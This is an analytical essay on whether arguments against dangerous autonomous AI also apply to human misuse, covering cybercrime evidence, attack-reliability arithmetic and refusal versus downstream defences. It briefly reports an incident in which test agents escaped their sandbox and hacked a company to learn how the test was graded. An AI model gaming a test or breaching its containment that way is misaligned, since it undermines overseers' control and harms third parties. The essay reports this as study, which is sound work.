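# How skeptics of dangerous AI agents assess the risk of human misuse

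## What agency skeptics deny and what counts as misuse

People who worry about a catastrophe from artificial intelligence have two rather different dangers in mind. An AI system might pursue aims that nobody gave it, and people might fail to stop it. Or people might use an AI system to do harm they already wanted to do, with the system working much as its makers designed it. An agency skeptic is someone who doubts that current AI methods will yield autonomous systems that cause catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The best-known agency skeptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", and critics of deep learning such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun. (Deep learning is the training of large neural networks on data, the method behind today's chatbots.)

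Skeptics' views on runaway machines do not determine what they think, or should think, about a criminal gang with a very capable model. The term "AI risk" covers harms that have little in common, so a few words need to be used carefully.

### Agency, skill and intent

Agency is the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing actions and changing course when one fails. An AI agent today is usually a language model connected to tools. If a programmer asks one to fix a bug, it will read the code, edit a file, run the tests and try again if they fail. Agency skeptics accept this kind of agency, in which a person supplies the goal. They deny that such a system will come to pursue a goal of its own, against people's wishes, and do so well enough to cause a catastrophe.

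Narrow capability means high skill in one domain, regardless of what the system can do in others. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, but it can't give legal advice. Language models cover far more ground, but their skill is still uneven, which researchers call jaggedness. A cryptographer compares working with the latest models to wading in a pond whose floor suddenly drops away, because a model is helpful up to a certain point and clueless past it, and that point keeps moving outwards (*Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, 2026).

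In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor classify harms by what the people involved intended. In an accident, the system fails at its job and nobody wanted the result. For example, the health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it on, among other things, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which predicts sepsis well but is useless for catching it early.

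In misalignment, by contrast, the system works as designed or commanded but acts against the intent of its developer or user, because the design or command failed to capture what they meant. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone sending a robot to the store to get paperclips "as quickly as possible". The robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips.

Misuse occurs when a person or organisation deliberately uses AI to cause harm. For example, a fraudster who wants the password of one employee at a large company might ask a model to write that employee a warm, well-informed email, and the model writes it well, exactly as asked.

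Misuse therefore depends on whose intent lies behind the harm, not on how much of the work the system does by itself. A criminal who tells an agent to break into a hospital's network is misusing it, even if the agent works all night unsupervised. Agents can also cause harm that no person intended. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see lessons in it about both alignment and security. LeCun blames bad engineering, and told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" inside leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments that were supposed to hold them. Whether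 it was misalignment or an accident is debatable, but it was not misuse, since no person set out to attack Hugging Face.

Some harms from AI fall outside misuse. When an employer replaces staff with software to cut costs, any harm to the staff is a by-product, and Narayanan and Kapoor class such effects as systemic risk. Their essay leaves out military AI, partly because so much of it is classified, so it is little help on what armies might do. Companies sometimes use "misuse" more broadly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases that the AI company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Another of the seven is illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs of Anthropic's model Claude without permission. That may cost the company a lot of money, but it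 is not comparable to an attack on a hospital.

A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the long failure of vital services. A deliberately released pathogen that killed tens of millions of people would be a catastrophe, and a cyberattack that left a large country without electricity for a winter probably would be too. Neither would be human extinction, so a person can consistently dismiss extinction as fantasy and still take a disaster of this size seriously.

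### Two kinds of skeptic

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread the way electricity and the internet did, slowly and under human control. In their account, better models change the world only when organisations put them to use, which takes time. Electric generators were common for nearly forty years before they showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably go on rising indefinitely, but they deny that capability by itself gives a system power. People decide what a system can access, and they can audit it, monitor it and build in automatic shutoffs. A system that took commands too literally would fail in low-stakes work long before anyone trusted it with anything important. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the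 argument that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot escape them by improving its own design.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either zero or 100%, and better measurements settled which. A forecast of nuclear war is different, because no amount of measuring today will reveal whether one is coming. Readers on both sides tend to miss that calling a risk speculative is a weaker claim than saying it is zero.

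In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underplayed jaggedness, the unevenness of AI capabilities across domains, and so had underestimated how fast models could improve in a domain such as cybersecurity. They still reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic.

The deep-learning skeptics focus on the technology rather than the institutions around it. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, ran AI research at Meta and now heads AMI Labs, a startup trying to build a different kind of AI. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, which LeCun thinks works because text, unlike the physical world, consists of discrete symbols. In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun told Gamble that on everyday tasks that need common sense and planning,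 "they're just never going to get there." French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports LeCun's view that the models can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless" with video or industrial sensor data. LeCun still doesn't consider agents harmless. At Brown University (2026), LeCun complained that almost no current agents can predict the results of their own actions, and added that this "might be dangerous".

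Marcus, a scientist and author, agrees with LeCun that language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. But in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), Marcus concluded that a system need not be very intelligent to do damage if it is unreliable, widely used and connected to everything, a conclusion LeCun does not draw. Marcus was still criticizing the reliability of generative AI in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026). The two disagree sharply about misuse. Marcus has long warned about criminals and terrorists using language models, while LeCun thinks many of the risks that people attribute to AI are overblown. The label "deep-learning skeptic" therefore describes a view about how language models work and does not predict what someone will say about the people who use them.

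### The attack on HAWK

A case from July 2026 illustrates narrow capability under human direction. Digital signatures let a browser verify a website's identity. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for new ones. HAWK was a candidate in the third round of that contest, and experts had spent two years looking for weaknesses in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK that the company's researchers found with an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview.

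HAWK relies on the problem of recognising when two lattices (regular grids of points in a very large number of dimensions) are the same shape viewed in different ways. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it for an attack, but they did not know whether this could be done. Mythos found such a symmetry, and the resulting attack roughly halves the effective length of a key. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but users would have to double their key size to restore the original level of security. Because HAWK's whole appeal was efficiency, its designers withdrew it.

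Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. The one researcher who oversaw the work had a background in theoretical computer science but no special knowledge of lattices. This researcher mostly managed the project, for example by giving advice on how to keep track of ideas. The agents read the literature, did the mathematics and ran the experiments. One agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another got it to work.

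Anthropic describes this work as research at the level of top experts. HAWK's designers are impressed too, but less so. Léo Ducas, one of them, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step. A human reached similar results later the same week. The designers' account is probably the better guide to what the model contributed to mathematics, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because the final step is what makes an attack work.

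The purpose here was benign. NIST runs its contest so that people will find flaws before anyone depends on the scheme, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing. A person also chose the target, and a second project in the same report shows how much that can matter. Another Anthropic researcher asked Claude to find better attacks on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. Claude at first judged the task impossible and later proposed switching to a different cipher, but the researcher told it to stay with AES. The researcher sent only three substantive messages over the three days that led to the main idea, and they mainly kept Claude working on a goal it would otherwise have dropped.

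So the HAWK case is evidence of skill, but it is not evidence for or against AI systems having aims of their own, now or in the future. It is not yet evidence of misuse either. Outsiders could not simply rent Mythos Preview in July 2026, and apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic reported in September involved its strongest classes of model. But $100,000 is not much money for a government or an organised criminal group.

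### What is left to be skeptical about

By December 2026 the leading models work as agents, alone or in large groups, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The newest include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) covered in *AI #195* in mid-November. LeCun's remark about planning is hard to maintain in its bluntest form after a project like the attack on HAWK, although mathematics, like code, is made of symbols, and LeCun never said the models were bad with symbols. Narayanan and Kapoor run a research team that tests agents. Their 2026 work, listed in *At a glance*, includes a paper on measuring how reliable agents are and an essay on why agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. These are complaints about where agents fail and how often. The claim that agents do not work is false, so agency skeptics now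 have to state their view as a claim about dangerous autonomy.

Stated that way, the view is incomplete. Let A be a catastrophe that an autonomous AI system causes in pursuit of its own goals, and let M be a catastrophe that people cause by misusing AI. The probability of at least one of them happening is no lower than the probability of M, however unlikely A is. Someone who thinks the risk from autonomous AI is low therefore still needs to estimate the risk from misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge this. They wrote in 2025 that they were more concerned about people using AI for their own ends, including terrorism and cyberwarfare, than about superintelligence, but they did not try to estimate the probability of any of these risks. How likely do agency skeptics think M is, and do their reasons for doubting A give them any grounds for thinking M is unlikely?

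## Whether arguments against dangerous agents also apply to human attackers

Agency skeptics give five main reasons for doubting that an AI system will cause a catastrophe by itself: AI has no aims of its own; organisations adopt new technology slowly; nobody gives a system real power until it has proved itself in work where mistakes do little harm; AI is unreliable and lacks common sense; and intelligence gives little power to something that cannot reach the physical world. Few skeptics give all five equal weight. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on slow adoption and the need for systems to prove themselves first, while LeCun and Marcus rely mostly on unreliability.

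A premise can be true, and a good reason not to fear runaway machines, without being a reason to worry less about criminals. One can test each premise by assuming it is true and asking whether it would make a person who controls the system and wants to do harm less likely to succeed. Some of the premises would make that person more likely to succeed.

### A tool without aims

When OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in the summer of 2026, some commentators read the agents' logs as the thoughts of a hostile mind. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport calls this reading close to research malpractice. Newport thinks the model was more likely generating made-up reasons for its outputs after the fact, based on common tropes in its training data.

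Even if Newport is right, people could still misuse AI, because a person with a goal needs only competence from the machine. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, the security expert Schneier (2026) treats people who use AI to hack and AIs that hack on their own as separate problems, and thinks neither needs a major breakthrough to get worse. Schneier's *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (2026) quotes a summary of the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September. According to the summary, agents increasingly did the reconnaissance, the break-ins and the data theft, while people picked the targets, set the goals and reviewed the important outputs. This division of labour is what skeptics describe when they call AI a tool.

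If anything, a lack of aims makes AI a better accomplice, because human accomplices can back out, demand a share or talk to the police. Today's models refuse many harmful requests, but that is because companies train them to, and a lack of aims gives no reason to expect refusals. A person can also supply the persistence that a model lacks, as the researcher did by keeping Claude working on the AES cipher.

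Very few people want to kill on a massive scale, and most cybercriminals want money, which is a reason to think catastrophic misuse is unlikely. Because this reason concerns human motives, a skeptic who relies on it has to defend it with evidence about terrorists and governments rather than neural networks.

### Slow adoption and its limit

Narayanan and Kapoor's most distinctive argument is about speed. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates AI methods, AI applications and AI adoption, and gives each its own timescale. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products that people can use. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, often with changes to firms, habits and laws. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based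 on the same work, Narayanan uses the example of an AI code editor, a product that applies the method of language models. Individuals first use it to make simple apps, and people adapt more deeply only later, moving towards extremely personalised software.

Each stage has limits on its speed. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast they could learn from real roads. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so a company that builds products for it has to learn the work sector by sector. People also change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given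 day.

These figures are averages, which are the right measure for judging when AI will transform the economy. The risk of misuse depends on the extremes. One person in a hundred using a tool well does not make a country much richer, but a hospital can lose its records if that person is a blackmailer.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption". They made this point in May 2026, in their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about safety. A ransomware gang needs no regulator's approval, has no procurement department or factory to redesign, and has no reason to hold back software because it might damage someone else's network.

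The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very fast, had made a related objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious ones, set the speed of adoption. Hospitals may spend years on an official sepsis tool, but one survey found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most such use is mundane, and cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The objection is debatable for medicine, because a few reckless doctors do not transform a health system, but it is nearly true by definition for misuse, because the attackers are the aggressive users.

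A skeptic could still fall back on a weaker premise, that criminals are slow to adopt AI too, and there is decent evidence for it. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) used the theory of how innovations spread to analyze 163 conversations on 21 cybercrime forums from the first seven months of 2025. They conclude that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of experimental curiosity. Many of the AI tools on sale to criminals were poor or were themselves scams. One forum member warned that WormGPT, the best known, had just passed its customers' requests on to ChatGPT. Users worried that AI companies would report them to the police, or that a criminal vendor had built in a back door to take the data they had stolen. Criminals also lack the investors and marketing departments that promote new software to everyone else.

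Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, reach a similar result from a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages. They treat cybercrime groups as small start-ups in an unusually harsh market and find little disruption so far. AI coding tools mostly helped people who already had skills. Beginners gained little because ready-made scripts worked and were easier to use.

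This partly supports the slow-adoption argument for everyday cybercrime. But Dupont and colleagues' data end in July 2025, and the Anthropic cases from the following year include attackers who used AI to steal passwords and compromise cloud services on an industrial scale. Dupont and colleagues also warn that forum members may keep their best methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues studied the criminal underground but not organised crime or states, which are the groups best placed to cause a catastrophe. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) describes how less skilled criminals may gain advanced capabilities. Most will never find a new software flaw themselves, but they can buy a service from someone who has packaged that skill. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the paper cites, expects only highly capable actors to get the full benefit of the best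 AI in the near term, which is reassuring about the number of attacks but not about the severity of the worst one.

Slow adoption can also increase the risk when defenders adopt new models later than attackers do, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor do not draw out. Defenders are organisations, and if hospitals take years to adopt useful software, they will probably take years to adopt better protection too. An attacker can use a new model in its first week, while a defender may not use it until its third year. According to the May 2026 essay, schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended, and fixing this will take investment and planning.

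Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the case for staying calm about misuse needs its own premises. While their argument about jobs depends on the speed of diffusion, their argument about misuse depends on society's ability to build resilience and on the offence-defence balance, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. The misuse argument requires that attacks pass through points where defenders can stop them, that AI helps defenders at those points at least as much as it helps attackers, and that defenders put this help in place soon enough. None of these conditions follows from slow diffusion, and the last is in some tension with it, because slow diffusion could also delay the defenders.

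Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in their 2025 guide that the economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other, as Thompson did. The small overlap also means that steady employment figures, which fit their economic predictions well, are not evidence that misuse is under control.

### Trials in low-stakes work

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a robot that stole paperclips when sent to the store for them would not be trusted with another errand, let alone with running a factory. But a thief who owned the robot would consider the same trial a success. Such trials remove behaviour that the owner dislikes, so they protect the public only when the owner and the public dislike the same things.

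The argument also assumes that an organisation decides whether a system has earned more power, but an attacker with a stolen password bypasses that decision. The audits and shutoffs that Narayanan and Kapoor favour have the same difficulty, because whoever runs the system also runs the controls. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, some of the surveillance systems that people had built with Claude kept running locally after Anthropic cut off access to the model. The 2025 guide describes Narayanan and Kapoor's safety case as mainly the claim that people can control AI without aligning it, perhaps without much difficulty. If they are right, that is reassuring about accidents and misalignment, but it does not prevent misuse by the person in control.

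Attackers test their tools, and the forum members studied by Dupont and colleagues were wary customers who asked for reviews, but AI companies have already done most of the testing. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals mostly used mainstream, legitimate products, not AI built for crime. In the forum study, ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads about legal AI tools. Companies have worked for years to make these products dependable for paying customers, and an attacker gets the benefit for the price of a subscription, or less with a stolen account.

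Even legitimate companies can be careless about testing. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that their original essay paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before outsiders adopt it.

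Part of the argument also applies to human attackers. If the operator of a power grid refuses to let an AI system control anything until it has a long record of good behaviour, an attacker has no such system to hijack. But Schneier, who distinguishes three kinds of AI hacking, considers people hacking AI systems the least important, and the refusal does nothing to stop attackers who use their own AI.

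### Unreliable tools and repeated attempts

Some attackers share the skeptics' low opinion of AI. In 2025, forum members complained that AI-written code was full of mistakes, and one compared relying on it to "handing a toddler a power tool". *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) rejects the view that attackers will avoid unreliable AI agents because attacks often require stealth and discipline. It argues that many successful techniques, including phishing kits (ready-made packages for stealing passwords), were unreliable at first and still made money at scale.

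Narayanan and Kapoor blame the slow progress of useful agents on the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what AI can do and what it does reliably. An agent that books the wrong flight one time in ten is a bad product because every mistake harms the customer. When a fraudster's email fails, the usual result is just that nobody answers it. Whether unreliability protects people from attackers therefore depends on how much a failure hurts the attacker and whether the attacker can try again.

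If an attack works 1% of the time and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next, the chance that all of n attempts fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. An attacker who can make 300 attempts will therefore probably succeed, even with a tool too unreliable for commercial use.

An attack might instead need ten steps in a row, each with a 90% chance of working and no second chances. The chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The attack will probably fail, even though each action is ninety times as likely to succeed as in the first case.

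Most of the difference comes from being able to retry failed steps. Suppose the attacker can notice a failed step and repeat it once without penalty. If each try fails 10% of the time, both tries fail only 1% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Without retries, the tool would have to be 99% reliable at every step to do as well.

Mass phishing, trying stolen passwords on thousands of accounts, and scanning the internet for servers that nobody has updated all resemble the 1% case. Each attempt takes little effort, and the attacker soon knows whether it worked. Looking for flaws in a program can be similar if the attacker has a copy of it, because the attacker can fail any number of times without the victim seeing. A long, quiet intrusion into a closely watched network is more like the ten-step chain, since one clumsy move can set off an alarm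 and end the operation. Laboratory work also resembles the chain, but is harder in that a failed step may waste weeks and may not look like a failure. Many real attacks combine the two patterns. For example, the attacker sends hundreds of emails to get into a network, then has to complete a chain of steps inside it.

The evidence from the criminal underground roughly fits this picture. Hughes and colleagues found that AI has mainly affected social media bots, some romance scams and the manipulation of search results, all of which tolerate failure well, and that it has had little effect on more technical cybercrime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model's success on tests where it can read a program's source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

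The 63% and 95% figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts seldom are. A thousand emails from the same model may share a telltale phrase that lets one filter stop them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method has such a flaw and never works, and a 50% chance that it works 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts now give a 43% chance of at least one success instead of 63%, and no number of attempts can raise that chance above 50%. Influence operations may be a real example, because whatever keeps people from reading one fake news site may also keep them from reading a hundred more. In Anthropic's cases, these operations produced huge amounts of content in many languages, but it often drew little genuine engagement.

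Attempts can also be dangerous for the attacker. If each one has a 1% chance of success and a 2% chance of getting the attacker caught, the attacker has only a one in three chance of succeeding before being caught, no matter how many times they try. The risk of being caught matters much more to someone buying suspicious equipment than to someone sending emails from a country that won't extradite them.

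Dependence between attempts sometimes helps the attacker instead. A failed attempt can show the attacker what to change next time, and agents working in parallel can make different mistakes, as they did in the attack on HAWK.

Unreliability gives more protection against very large harms than against ordinary crime. Success in the phishing example is one stolen password, which is far from a catastrophe, and the steps in between may well form a chain. The exception is a flaw in widely used software, because the attacker has to find it only once, however wasteful the method, and can then use it against many victims.

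The claim that agents lack common sense is the weaker half of the skeptics' point here, because it is about AI systems working alone. Even if agents are as bad at foreseeing consequences as LeCun believes, an attacker who reviews their work can make up for some of that weakness, for instance by noticing that a plan is absurd or a target is worthless.

### Harm in software and harm that needs materials

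Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think it matters more than intelligence in assessing what AI might do. A program in a data centre has little such power unless somebody connects it to outside systems. But a human attacker can make that connection, and already has hands, a bank account and a legal identity. The risk of misuse therefore depends on what the attacker still lacks and whether AI can supply it.

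Some harms require software skills that the attacker lacks. Stealing data, emptying accounts and locking a company out of its own computers all happen inside machines that are already connected to each other, so the premise offers almost no protection against them. AI can supply the missing skill. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes how Claude Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kapoor and Narayanan now single out cyberoffence as an urgent risk because it has unusual properties that let agents carry it out autonomously. The effects can also be physical, because victims already use computers to open valves and switch power lines.

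Other harms need materials and laboratory work. To release a pathogen, an attacker must first make or obtain one. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may lower some of the information barriers, but they point out that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. A human attacker can carry out the physical work that a chatbot can only explain, though perhaps badly. Each of these steps takes time and money, and some involve a supplier who may ask questions. Only laboratory trials can show how far AI advice makes up for missing skill, but the need for these steps clearly still lowers the risk. It would lower it less if more laboratories ran experiments for customers who sent instructions over the internet, because software would then replace some of the handwork.

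Unreliability and the need for physical access, the two premises with some force against misuse, mostly protect against the same attacks. Laboratory failures are expensive and the physical barriers are real, while someone attacking software can often fail with little loss and needs no materials. A skeptic who cites both premises therefore has two reasons to doubt that AI will soon help someone make a biological weapon, but little reason to doubt that it will help someone attack a hospital's computers.

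| Skeptics' premise | Result for misuse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no aims of its own | Does not carry over | The attacker supplies the aim, and a tool without aims is easier to direct |
| Organisations adopt technology slowly | Does not carry over | Attackers can skip organisational adoption while defenders cannot; slow uptake among criminals limits everyday crime more than the worst attacks |
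| Systems must prove themselves in low-stakes use | Does not carry over | Attackers take access without permission, and use products that others have already tested |
| AI is unreliable and lacks common sense | Carries over in part | Strong where failures are costly or steps form a chain, weak where attempts are cheap and repeatable |
| Intelligence gives little power without physical access: harm done in software | Does not carry over | The targets are already connected |
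| Intelligence gives little power without physical access: harm that needs materials | Carries over | The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill |

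## Whether to stop misuse in the model or at the point of attack

Human attackers can skip most of the delays that slow AI down elsewhere, so stopping them takes deliberate effort. One way is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this should not be the main defence, because a model can know so little about the person using it. Their argument does not depend on whether machines will ever have goals of their own.

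### The context argument

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call refusals extremely brittle and doubt that anyone will be able to fix them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether a capability is harmful depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. The model often lacks that context.
3. Training a model to refuse will therefore either block many legitimate uses or fail to stop a determined attacker.
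4. The main defences against misuse must therefore lie downstream of the model, where an attack would do its harm.

Their example is a phishing attack on employees of a large company. The attacker first scans social media profiles for personal information, as recruiters and salespeople do every day. The attacker then picks out employees who have posted something useful, such as a conference they plan to attend, just as a sales team looks for leads. Next, the attacker asks a model to write each of them a friendly, personal message, much as marketing departments do. Finally, the attacker uses the passwords that victims gave away to log in to their accounts.

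Narayanan and Kapoor write that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. That is hard to accept for the last one, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to sign in with a stranger's password, but the attacker doesn't need a language model for that step. The other three look like ordinary office work. They become an attack only in combination, and only the attacker's own program combines them, by calling the model and passing results from one step to the next, so the model receives just a request for a persuasive email.

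A company could give its model more context, such as a user's search history, before the model answers or refuses a request. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks the principle of least privilege, the security rule that a system should have access only to what its job requires. Giving the model this access would also create a new store of private data for thieves to target.

A mail filter has better information than the model. It can check the sender's address, where a link leads and whether hundreds of other people received something similar, and these checks work whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Browsers can warn people about malicious websites, operating systems can block unauthorised access, and companies can train their staff. Security engineers developed these defences over decades against human fraudsters, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen them against attackers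 who use AI. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control dangerous materials and screen DNA orders.

These skeptics don't oppose training models to refuse harmful requests. They credit such training with making language models fit to sell, and they accept that it makes misuse harder for casual attackers. Their claim is about which defence should be the main one, so evidence that refusals stop some people does not refute it.

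### Resilience and nonproliferation

For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to favour resilience over nonproliferation. Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They include export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Resilience is a society's capacity, built up in advance, to withstand and recover from harm. A resilient society would suffer less if someone stole a company's best model or published an equally good one.

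Skeptics argue that nonproliferation can't be maintained in practice. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, so the knowledge needed to build a capable model is already widespread. Governments and rich companies can easily afford the training, and it gets cheaper every year for everyone else. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. Inspectors might watch a few enormous data centres, but that becomes impractical once smaller ones are enough to train a capable model.

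They also think nonproliferation makes failures worse. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw will affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that has relied on keeping a capability out of the wrong hands will have no other defence if a model leaks or someone finds a cheaper way to train one.

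The point about training costs applies better to states than to small groups. A terrorist cell or a ransomware gang will probably download a large model rather than train one. Only a handful of companies publish the strongest open weights, so there is a chokepoint for this kind of attacker after all. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, names DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI as makers of the best open models. All three are Chinese, so an American licensing law would not close the chokepoint.

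Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience policies, including early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, legal protection for researchers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They think these will help no matter what AI turns out to be. They are more cautious about promoting open models, which would make AI available to defenders and prevent a few companies from controlling it. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, but they still recommend it and want policymakers to be ready to change course.

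### The exchange with Derek Thompson

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls the original essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI, but asks, "But what if it's wrong?" Kapoor and Narayanan set out the objection in their May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Every general-purpose technology brings risks that are hard to predict from earlier ones, but Thompson thinks AI is worse than most because even its developers don't know in advance which dangerous abilities will emerge. Thompson says a technology that is abnormal in this way "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

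Thompson did not say what those regulations would be, so Kapoor and Narayanan supply their own account of what makes an intervention extraordinary. It has three marks:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts people because of harm that someone expects and has not yet demonstrated. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
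- It bypasses normal governance, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary testing before a model's release fairly low on this scale, and they call export controls on chips modest. They worry about escalation. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive, but it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no comparable physical ingredient to control, so a government serious about enforcement would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the publication of research. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

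They also point to earlier scares. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. This history fits the context argument rather well, because the final law depended on what a person knew and intended, which a model has to guess within seconds while a court can investigate it afterwards.

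The three marks are less good at separating bad interventions from good ones. A law that made companies screen DNA orders would be precautionary and would burden firms that have never harmed anyone, yet Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening. They could answer that screening is narrow and cheap, while restricting a general-purpose model affects everyone who uses it. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on the size of the burden, which is not one of the marks. The third mark concerns only procedure, so a licensing law for AI models that Congress debated and passed would not have it.

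Thompson's point about unexpected abilities still holds despite the reply. Such abilities are a problem for resilience too, because defenders can't easily prepare for a capability that nobody has foreseen. But some preparation, such as keeping backups, helps against almost anything.

### Requests that are dangerous in any context

The first premise is true of requests to write emails but much less true of some others. Hardly anyone with a good purpose needs a chatbot to give them complete instructions for producing a nerve agent in quantity, and the few who do can get them elsewhere, so a company loses almost nothing by training its model to refuse. For requests like this, the company mostly doesn't have to choose between being too restrictive and being ineffective, and all that matters is whether the refusal works.

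This exception covers some of the worst harms, but it is narrow. Most of what a weapons project needs to know is ordinary chemistry or biology, and a model that refused to discuss those would be useless to students and doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote only that the model *often* lacks context, so their argument allows for exceptions. Their example is one of the cases that best fit the argument.

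The second premise concerns the information available to a model, but the company hosting the model has more, because it can look across all of a customer's requests. A company that couldn't identify phishing from one friendly email to an accountant could probably identify it from two thousand, sent to accountants at different firms and each asking the reader to log in somewhere. The least-privilege objection has little force here, because the company already has the requests and doesn't need anyone's search history, though customers do give up some privacy. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in passing that proprietary models may be easier to monitor, but they don't connect this to their argument about context.

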